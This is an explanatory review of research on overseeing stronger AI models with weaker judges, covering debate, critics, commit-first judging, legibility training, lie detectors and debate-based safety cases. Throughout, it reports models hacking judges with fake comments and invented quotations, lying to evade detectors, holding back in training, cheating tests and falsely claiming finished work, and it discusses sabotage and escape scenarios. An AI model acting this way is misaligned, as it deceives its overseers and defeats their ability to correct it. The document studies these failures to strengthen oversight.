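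Earlier experiments had already shown that debate doesn't help every weak judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine datasets before four judges, three of them weaker models. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate also made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was alone. When everyone saw the same material, debate made little or no difference for the middling judges, and the weakest judge did better alone.

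In those 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges accepted its wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. A stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy of that model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many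 right answers as before.

In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. For example, when the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the answer itself 82% of the time in consultancy but 31% of the time in debate.

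Five pairings are too few to establish this rule, but it is plausible, and a much stronger model would usually meet its condition about the critic's ability. Where debate helped, however, judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, which is reassuring only if the critic gives its best answer. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree freely and didn't train it to win.

### Training a critic to win

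A critic rewarded for winning has a reason to object to everything. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this incentive in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model gives the verdicts. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task well, and in this study it meant judge hacking.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to its votes, so a solution that won six votes earned the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them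 only to measure accuracy.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, these tricks didn't become common.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
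| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With the critic, accuracy held up after its peak instead of falling. This matters more than the critic's 2-point advantage at the peak, because a developer who has no correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment. But debate training used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the difference.

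The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers then penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and others in which accuracy improved but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

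The word limit didn't make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because agreeing earned it nothing. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy. Replies made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but those critics weren't trained to win.

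In a test with more worrying results for honest models, the researchers rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. So a strong model can identify a wrong answer and still have trouble convincing a weak judge that it is wrong.

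### Does the gap or the judge set the pace?

If a wide capability gap between model and judge makes judge hacking fast, every new generation of models will be harder to supervise with the same judges. If the judge's own ability matters more, improving the judge might be enough. Wang tried to separate these explanations by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems against eight judges, in 12 pairings.

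Judges accepted more and more answers, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. The wrong solutions they accepted were often fluent. In one, the model correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang measured how deeply a judge had been fooled as the share of wrong answers it now accepted, among those it would have rejected at the start. Judges that were better at scoring right answers above wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69). The evidence about how quickly judges are fooled is weaker. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion model than a 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model. If the size of the advantage determined the speed, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long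 to be fooled. Instead, it passed the halfway mark on this measure after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge.

That favors the judge's own ability as the explanation, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and the exception solved the problems about as well as the model it judged. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the model is much stronger than the judge.

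### Fooling three judges at once

Using several judges is an obvious defence, since a trick that works on one might fail on another. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this defence with self-play, in which a model writes answers, judges them itself, and trains to produce more of the kind it accepted. The 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems without being allowed to reason at length, which kept its accuracy near 20%. During training, its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy didn't change.

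Zhou then rewarded the model only when three judges from different companies' model families all accepted an answer. The three unanimously accepted 41.2% of its wrong answers before training and 73.3% afterward. The false positive rate of a larger judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. AI judges on a panel already share many mistakes. Here, they all responded to how plausible an answer looked, so training could satisfy them all by making wrong answers more plausible.

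The damage depends on how often the model is wrong, because a judge can't approve more wrong answers than the model gives. At 20% accuracy, approval could exceed accuracy by at most 80 points, and the actual gap was about 74. When the model could reason at length and got 84% right, the gap was only about 9 points. A stronger model limits the gap on tasks it can do, but it will also take on harder tasks where it is often wrong.

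### Making the judge answer first

Commit-first judging, in which the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, worked much better. When Zhou only told a judge to recompute the answer while checking, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the same judge had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout.

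A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge could reason at length and solved 93% of the problems, so that rate could be at most 7%. But it was much better at the task than the model it judged, which makes this a poor test of a weak judge. In a programming test, committing to their own solution first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

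*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) showed how the defence fails. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of short programs, and an automatic search kept those that scored best on visible tests and on the verdict of a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests were then used to find wrong programs that had scored well. Two of the four tasks produced none. The table shows the other two, with two runs of 96 programs for each method.

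| Task | Judge's own answer | High-scoring wrong programs, usual judging | High-scoring wrong programs, commit-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging number ranges | Right | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading written durations | Wrong | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the durations task, the judge rewarded programs for agreeing with its mistake. In one run, the programs got the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's own answer. The success on the other task may have been partly luck, since the judge solved that task in only one of three attempts. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it every time and was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs, even under the usual method. So a model that is more capable in general can be a worse judge of a particular task.

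Gozel suggests having the judge attempt a sample of tasks beforehand and scoring its answers with hidden tests, which cost only pennies here. But that requires tasks with known answers. When the judge is much weaker than the model, commit-first judging also penalises the model for being right where the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge solves two thirds of the problems and always gives the same answer to a given problem. A flawless model would match it two thirds of the time, while a model that copied the judge's mistakes would match it every time.

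### What carries over to people

The particular tricks probably don't carry over to people. A person would notice a solution labeled as the judge's own work. AI judges also learned from much the same kind of text as the models they judge, so they may share blind spots that people don't have. But Wen and colleagues found that training exploited people's errors too, so the general pattern isn't limited to AI judges. People may also share the weakness for long arguments, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage in persuading people disappeared when they limited how much it wrote and how fast.

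Human evaluators can also learn by noticing a new trick and warning one another, as the quiz takers who came to trust Claude less suggest. Nobody taught the judges in these training experiments to recognise the tricks, and each judge either stayed fixed or changed only because it was itself the model being trained. In RLHF, however, the model mostly trains against a reward model, which is as fixed as these AI judges until the developer refits it.

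People get tired, however, and an AI judge doesn't, so these experiments don't show how well a person would judge after a thousand verdicts. The AI judge's written assessments did shrink from about 3,000 words to 500 when the 2026 solver trained without a critic, but that was a response to what the solver wrote.

Knowledge is harder to compare, because a small AI judge is weaker than its model at nearly everything, while a person may know a lot about one subject and little about the next. People also seem to use debate differently from AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models. Experiments with AI judges may therefore understate how much debate helps people.

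Commit-first judging is easy to try with people, who could write down an answer before reading the model's. It should help evaluators who can do the task but tend to defer to a confident answer. It probably won't help evaluators with tasks they can't do. The freelancers Recchia and colleagues studied also gave an estimate first, but still became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers.

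## Which working conditions make evaluators harder to mislead?

Besides choosing whether an evaluator commits to an answer first, developers can change how the model writes its answers, when the evaluator gives her verdict, which outputs get a closer look and how heavily to train the model on the results. They also decide whom to hire and how much time to allow.

### Answers that are easier to check

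Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics. The model began to write longer solutions and solve each problem in several ways. Its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking such solutions as when checking less heavily optimised ones.

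The researchers' remedy was a game between two models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, predicts whether each is right. In its helpful role, the prover gets the highest reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that do. In each new round, the researchers train a fresh verifier on a mixture that includes the previous provers' solutions, then train a fresh prover against it. Every round requires problems with known correct answers.

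In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution and gave 15,983 verdicts. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, they judged these solutions about as accurately as those the model had written before training, and the model solved many more problems.

The wrong solutions in that test were mistakes the model made in its helpful role. Only a ten-person pilot tested the sneaky role, and participants' accuracy fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and could have improved with practice or grown tired. But the decline is plausible, because the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One late solution, about the cost of paint, sets out every step clearly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This raises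 the paint needed from three gallons to four, and the cost for each of two people from $75 to $100. The clear style that helps people check an honest model's work can therefore also be used by a dishonest one.

The gap in training compute between the prover and the verifier also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Better settings might have fixed this, but it may also mean that people would have trouble checking much stronger models.

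Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy after translation was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. A translator that keeps the solver's answer also has to argue for it when it is wrong.

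### Judging after the consequences are known

People often rate advice before they act on it, so their rating depends on a prediction that the model's answer can influence. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating. In its training set-up, a simulated customer talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. Another language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, before the customer rates the chatbot. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

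In a test of the result, 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (of 5) | Rating after the outcome (of 5) | Objective score | Regret rate |
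|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings given in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their immediate ratings didn't show that one was leading them into bad purchases. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters. However, people tested only finished chatbots, using replies written in advance, and the ratings used in training came from a language model.

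Hindsight is less useful when the consequences stay hidden. In the human study, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot could have talked someone out of a good purchase without the rating reflecting it. A fault in a program might not appear for years. Simulating the future avoids the wait, but it only shows consequences that the simulator can predict.

Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot's own underlying model can safely run the simulation, because it gains nothing from errors that don't depend on its answers. Their argument is reasonable for a model that has only drifted towards pleasing people. A model with its own aims might distort the simulation too, so a developer worried about this should use a different model for it.

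### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activations can reveal that it is lying even when its text looks fine. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used this to decide which answers get expensive review. Their lie detector is the kind of probe Wen and colleagues tried. The developer trains it on a small set of answers labeled truthful or deceptive, then runs it on the rest. A careful evaluator judges the answers the probe flags, and a cheaper evaluator, who is easier to fool, judges the others.

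The test used a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with it. The truthful reply admits what happened and the deceptive one denies it.

Fixed probabilities stood in for the evaluators, who preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. Suppose the detector catches 70% of lies. A lie then wins

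0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 73% ≈ 30%

of comparisons, so honesty looks like the better policy. Yet when the detection rate was below about 70%, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. The 30% is an average over all lies, but training can find the lies that escape detection, and those usually win.

The same method produced mostly honest models when the detection rate was high enough. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of paired answers and doesn't let the model try out new ones, also produced mostly honest models, and kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

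*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that larger models gave fewer undetected deceptive answers when the lie detector's detection rate was high. With a detection rate of 99% during labelling, the share of answers that were deceptive and escaped detection after training fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 14% in the largest (405 billion). Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar trend at high detection rates.

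The larger models' reward models learned the cheap evaluator's preference for undetected lies as well as the smaller models' did, and sometimes better. But the larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and training kept them close to that starting point. The improvement therefore depends partly on starting with a fairly honest model, and it still leaves a rate of 14%, or about one answer in seven.

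The detector also needs to be trained on data similar to the answers it will check. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, when catching 90% of lies, a detector trained on similar data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are lies. If the detector wrongly flags 0.3% of honest answers, the careful evaluator has about 120 answers to review. If it wrongly flags 43%, she has about 4,350.

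A simpler version penalises every flagged answer, so it needs no careful evaluator once the detector is ready. It reduced undetected deception about as much as the full method did. However, the dataset doesn't measure how useful answers are, so the experiment can't show what a model loses when it is also penalised for honest answers.

A stronger adversary could evade a deception detector by leaving out important facts. In one example, an activist asks an AI assistant how her protest plans are going, and the assistant has information that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. Its answer warns her about police and counter-protesters but doesn't mention the leak. The detector gave this answer a lower deception score than it gave a truthful answer from another run. Detection may also fail if training has made wrong answers convincing without the model representing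 them as false, since there would be no lie to detect. That could be why the probe failed for Wen and colleagues.

No people took part in either lie-detector experiment. Every lie contradicted something in the conversation, so an evaluator who read it all carefully could have caught it. Neither experiment tested the harder case, in which the evaluator has no way of knowing.

### Letting evaluators decline to judge

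An evaluator who must give a verdict will sometimes guess, and the model then trains on her guesses. If she goes by how confident the answer sounds, her guesses add systematic error as well as noise. Letting her say "I can't tell" would remove some of this error, but the developer has to decide what reward the model gets when she does.

Suppose the model gains 1 point for approval, loses 1 for rejection and gets 0 for "I can't tell". An answer with probability p of approval scores 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. Training then rewards the model for making its weaker answers impossible to judge. Treating "I can't tell" as a rejection removes that incentive, but it also penalises right answers that are hard to check. The model would learn to stay within what evaluators already understand, which wastes much of the benefit of a stronger model.

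Another option is to leave unjudged answers out of the preference data. The model would still learn about those questions, because the reward model scores every answer by extending patterns from the questions people did judge. If expert-sounding prose usually accompanied right answers on easy questions, the reward model may favor it on hard ones too. A developer could also keep the unjudged questions out of reinforcement learning, although habits learned elsewhere would still carry over. Recording unjudged answers as ties would be a mistake, because it trains the reward model to score a right and a wrong answer equally.

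Abstaining helps only if evaluators do it when they are likely to be wrong. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested this with AI models on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. GPT-5.5 answered and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as verifier. The system had high confidence in 52% of its answers and was right on 59.0% of those, compared with 31.0% of the rest. Keeping only the high-confidence answers would have raised accuracy, but 41% of the answers it kept would still have been wrong. On the 25 engineering questions, the high-confidence answers were less accurate than the rest, at 31.2% compared with 55.6%.

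These figures don't show how well people would abstain, and neither model was trying to mislead the other. An adversarial model would gain most by making the evaluator feel sure, so that she doesn't abstain. Recchia and colleagues found that even honest mistakes by GPT-4 could make people feel sure after they had researched the question.

### Limiting how far training can go

All these measures leave some errors for training to exploit. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point can limit the damage. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the trained model's, then

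KL = sum over all y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

This is zero when the two models behave identically. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible policy, then

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Suppose a model gives a plain right answer 99% of the time and a polished wrong one 1% of the time. Evaluators prefer the wrong one in 75% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of ln 3 in reward. With β = 1, its odds triple and it appears about 3% of the time. With β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, and it appears 99.8% of the time. Weakening the penalty can therefore turn a modest human bias into nearly all of the model's behavior.

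The penalty restricts useful learning as well as harmful learning. By the same calculation, if the rare answer were the right one and evaluators preferred it just as often, a β of 1 would also hold it to about 3%. As in the 2020 experiment with summaries, an intermediate penalty works best, but approval scores can't reveal the right setting if the model is already fooling the evaluators.

Cundy and Gleave varied the penalty strength, β, with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. They doubt that a strong penalty is practical for frontier models, because developers have been using weaker and weaker penalties to train reasoning models.

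A penalty for diverging from the starting model also does little good if that model is already deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the starting model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. A limit on the average divergence also still permits large changes in rare cases. Raising the probability of a misleading answer from 0.1% to near certainty adds about 6.9 to the divergence on that question, but only 0.007 to the average if it happens on one question in 1,000.

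Fresh labels are meant to stop the reward model from going stale, as it did in Pong. Kirchner and colleagues tested a form of this. They trained a prover only to raise the verifier's score. Once its accuracy fell below 20%, they trained a new verifier on data that included the latest right and wrong solutions, then started again. In later rounds, accuracy generally took more training to collapse. But in the same flawed pilot, people were not significantly better at judging the solutions from later rounds.

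The new labels in that test came from known answers. Fresh human labels cost more, and they don't help if the model already fools the labelers.

### Choosing, training and paying evaluators

Other failures come from carelessness or lack of skill, and better hiring and training should help with those. Selection and training may partly explain why Khan and colleagues' debate judges did so well, and practice seems to have helped the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study. Bonuses look less effective, since people who could earn them still fell for wrong answers in experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues.

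None of these experiments randomly assigned evaluators to different levels of selection, practice or pay, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. Practice works best when evaluators get feedback on their mistakes, which requires questions with known answers.

Evaluators who spend more time on each answer give fewer verdicts. If the learning signal is proportional to the Youden index J and noise falls with the square root of the number of verdicts, doubling J helps about as much as collecting four times as many verdicts. An evaluator who takes three minutes per answer instead of 45 seconds gives a quarter as many verdicts, so the extra time is worthwhile only if it at least doubles J. But if the extra time raises J from below zero to above it, it is worth almost any reduction in the number of verdicts, because no number of the faster verdicts would train the model in the right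 direction.

UK AISI treats the value of giving evaluators extra time as an open question. It also asks whether evaluators can learn to spend little time on very easy and very hard cases, where more thought rarely changes the verdict. An adversarial model could exploit that habit by making a wrong answer look too hard to be worth checking.

Developers can check evaluators by mixing test items with known answers into their ordinary work. Suppose an evaluator sees 20 wrong answers this way and passes if she approves no more than four. Someone who approves 10% of wrong answers would pass about 96% of the time, while someone who approves half would pass 0.6% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues similarly used known answers to exclude four people whose accuracy they couldn't distinguish from guessing.

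Test items with planted errors might also help evaluators stay alert. UK AISI points out that people who audit AI systems for rare failures will see mostly acceptable work, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. Planting errors means evaluators see them more often, although an evaluator who gets used to the planted kind may look only for those.

A test like this goes out of date as the model changes, so its items should come from the current model's wrong answers. A sneaky prover could supply more. But the test can only include questions that somebody can answer, so passing it is weak evidence that an evaluator can judge answers to questions nobody can answer.

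The table shows which kinds of error each condition addresses and how much anyone has tested it on people facing a model trained to mislead them.

| Condition | Error it addresses | Human test against a model trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Legible outputs | Evaluators can't follow the work in the time they have | Only a flawed ten-person pilot, in which accuracy fell |
| Hindsight feedback | Evaluators mispredict the consequences | Partly: 200 people tried finished chatbots, but simulated ratings trained them |
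| Lie detectors | Evaluators miss lies that the model represents internally | No, only simulated evaluators |
| Abstention | Evaluators guess when they don't know | No, only AI models that weren't trained to mislead |
| KL penalty | Training amplifies small errors in the reward | Not with lie detectors; people did rate summaries in the 2020 experiment |
| Fresh labels | The reward model becomes outdated | Only the flawed pilot, with labels from known answers and no clear gain |
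| Selection, practice and pay | Evaluators are careless or unskilled | Wen and colleagues used screening and bonuses, but didn't vary them |
| More time | Evaluators check too little | Not varied by Wen and colleagues or Kirchner and colleagues |
| Seeded test items | Developers don't notice unreliable evaluators | Not as a defence; Kirchner and colleagues used known answers to exclude people |

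## When could a safety argument rest on human judgement?

Better working conditions can reduce evaluators' errors but won't eliminate them, so a developer who relies on human feedback also has to show that the remaining errors won't do serious harm. The developer can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them, and it should list the facts that would undermine the argument.

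Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment researchers for borrowing the term while departing from the practice. Their cases mostly justify releasing a system that is already built, whereas established safety engineering uses the case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

### A safety case that relies on debate

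In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a developer would have to show about a model trained through debate. They say the safety argument is weak with current techniques, and they wrote it partly to find out which evidence is missing.

Their example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking data. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. A second copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. This copy would need its own safety case, because it could mislead or even blackmail the people it talks to.

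The case for the agent rests on four claims.

| Claim | Where the human judge matters | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate rewards correct answers | Directly, because verdicts decide what the debaters learn | A proof about the protocol, and trial debates that measure people's systematic errors |
| Training has found the best way to play | Indirectly, because playing well means being honest only if the judge is accurate | Signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee that the agent didn't hold back |
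| The agent stays honest in use | Directly, because training continues with the same kind of verdicts | A check that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Partly, because the agent could manipulate people into accepting a false paper | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and outside checks that the developer follows the rules |

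The claim that debate rewards correct answers depends most on people. Since nobody can check the answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a version of Irving's M, the full procedure that debate is meant to shorten. In their version, M would list every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge would rule on each branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly right.

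M can't be right if its judges are predictably wrong. In mathematics, a developer could compare people's verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge research plans well. Without known answers, the developer can only check that verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. It's also unclear how much systematic error would be too much. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. One remedy they suggest is to let debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong. Irving develops this idea in the ε-fraction rule.

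A model that imitates human judges would give most of the verdicts, so the developer also has to show that it imitates them faithfully. The model might deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Tests could show that the judge model isn't capable of this deception, but that will be harder to show for more capable models.

M could also fail even if the judges were perfect, because a judge who saw only one subclaim wouldn't notice if a word changed meaning elsewhere in the argument. Prover–estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, doesn't prevent this.

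### Holding back, and continuing to train

Even if debate rewards honesty, training might not produce it. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed check samples many answers from a trusted model and treats the best one as the minimum the agent should achieve with further training. Another keeps one debater fixed and trains its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

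Such a guarantee is much less useful if the judge is unreliable, because an agent that tries every strategy against a judge with predictable weaknesses will find them sooner.

To keep the agent honest during deployment, the developer would have every answer and action debated and retrain the agent at regular intervals. The developer would also run several debates on each finished paper and use the paper only if the judges found it true in all of them. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five debates about 0.03% of the time, but if it relied on a mistake that the judges always make, it would pass all five.

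For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. They then argue that sabotage requires more bad actions than the agent is likely to get away with in one run. Suppose a run contains 200 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage requires five bad actions, about 5% of runs will contain enough bad actions for sabotage. If it requires ten, about one run in 25,000 will.

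The argument depends mostly on the independence assumption. A developer would also see an average error rate of 1% over 100 such runs if the agent behaved perfectly in 99 of them and took only bad actions in the other. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop runs from coordinating, but copies of the same model might make the same choice without communicating.

### When errors are affordable

A safety argument can rest on human judgement only in a low-stakes setting, which Paul Christiano defined in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so we care only about the model's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the model starts making a new kind of mistake, the developer can correct it before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes setting, one wrong answer that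 a human approves can cause a disaster.

Christiano's formal version compares the model with one that always makes aligned decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay before the developer can retrain on it, measured in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. The mathematics guarantees this only for simpler learning problems than training a neural network, though Christiano expects something similar to hold. It also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is, which human judgement isn't. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a second term, where ε′ is the share of answers that are still wrong when both debaters play about as well as possible:

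ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

If ρ and k are both 1 and ε′ is 1%, each term is 100 after 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants. After a million decisions, the first is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. Retraining helps the model adapt to new situations, but it can't remove errors that the judge keeps rewarding.

### The same error rate in two settings

Suppose evaluators have to decide on 10,000 wrong outputs and approve 1% of them, so 100 get through.

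In the low-stakes setting, the model answers questions for an internal help desk, and each wrong answer costs $50 to fix. The total cost is $5,000, and the developer can retrain the model on the mistakes that staff report.

In the high-stakes setting, the outputs are requests for access that would let an AI agent escape the developer's control, and one approval is enough. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one approval is

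1 − 0.99^10,000

which is practically 100%. Even if only 100 of the requests were dangerous, the chance would be 63%.

To keep the risk of approving any of 10,000 dangerous requests below 1%, evaluators could approve only about one in a million. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million dangerous test requests with no approvals. At three minutes each, that is 150,000 hours of work, and the test still wouldn't include tricks that a stronger model discovers later.

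Buhl and colleagues suggest some measures for high-stakes settings, such as debating several candidate actions before the agent carries one out. They also suggest that people may be less likely to miss the most serious errors. That is plausible for accidental mistakes, but an adversarial model would look for serious errors that people miss.

A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world in which big changes take thousands of small steps and people understand none of them. The harm from each step can be tolerable while the overall situation gets worse. Retraining helps only if somebody can eventually tell that the earlier steps were mistakes.

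### People approving safety research done by AI

An offline agent that writes research papers can be high-stakes, even though people can check a paper before they use it. If the paper is about whether the next model is safe, and people release that model because of it, a single wrong approval could do serious harm. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examined this use of AI. Three of its four authors had also worked on the debate safety case.

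Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents help people estimate the probability that the next generation of agents isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability looks high enough, the developer releases those agents, which then help assess their successors. The researchers assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the work, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong, because much of the research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

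One reason is that training a model on reviewers' approval would make its remaining mistakes more likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Wen and colleagues found this effect in short programs and answers to reading-comprehension questions.

AI mistakes may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and gives the test file a name that reveals its purpose. The model could then detect the test and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, but they do cite two developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples.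 These figures show that current models misreport their work, but such mistakes are still relatively easy to catch.

The argument about correlated evidence is the strongest, because it applies even when no individual paper contains a mistake. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in 10 million cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, there is at least a 10% chance that all ten are misleading. Agents that share weights and training data will probably share more assumptions than human researchers do.

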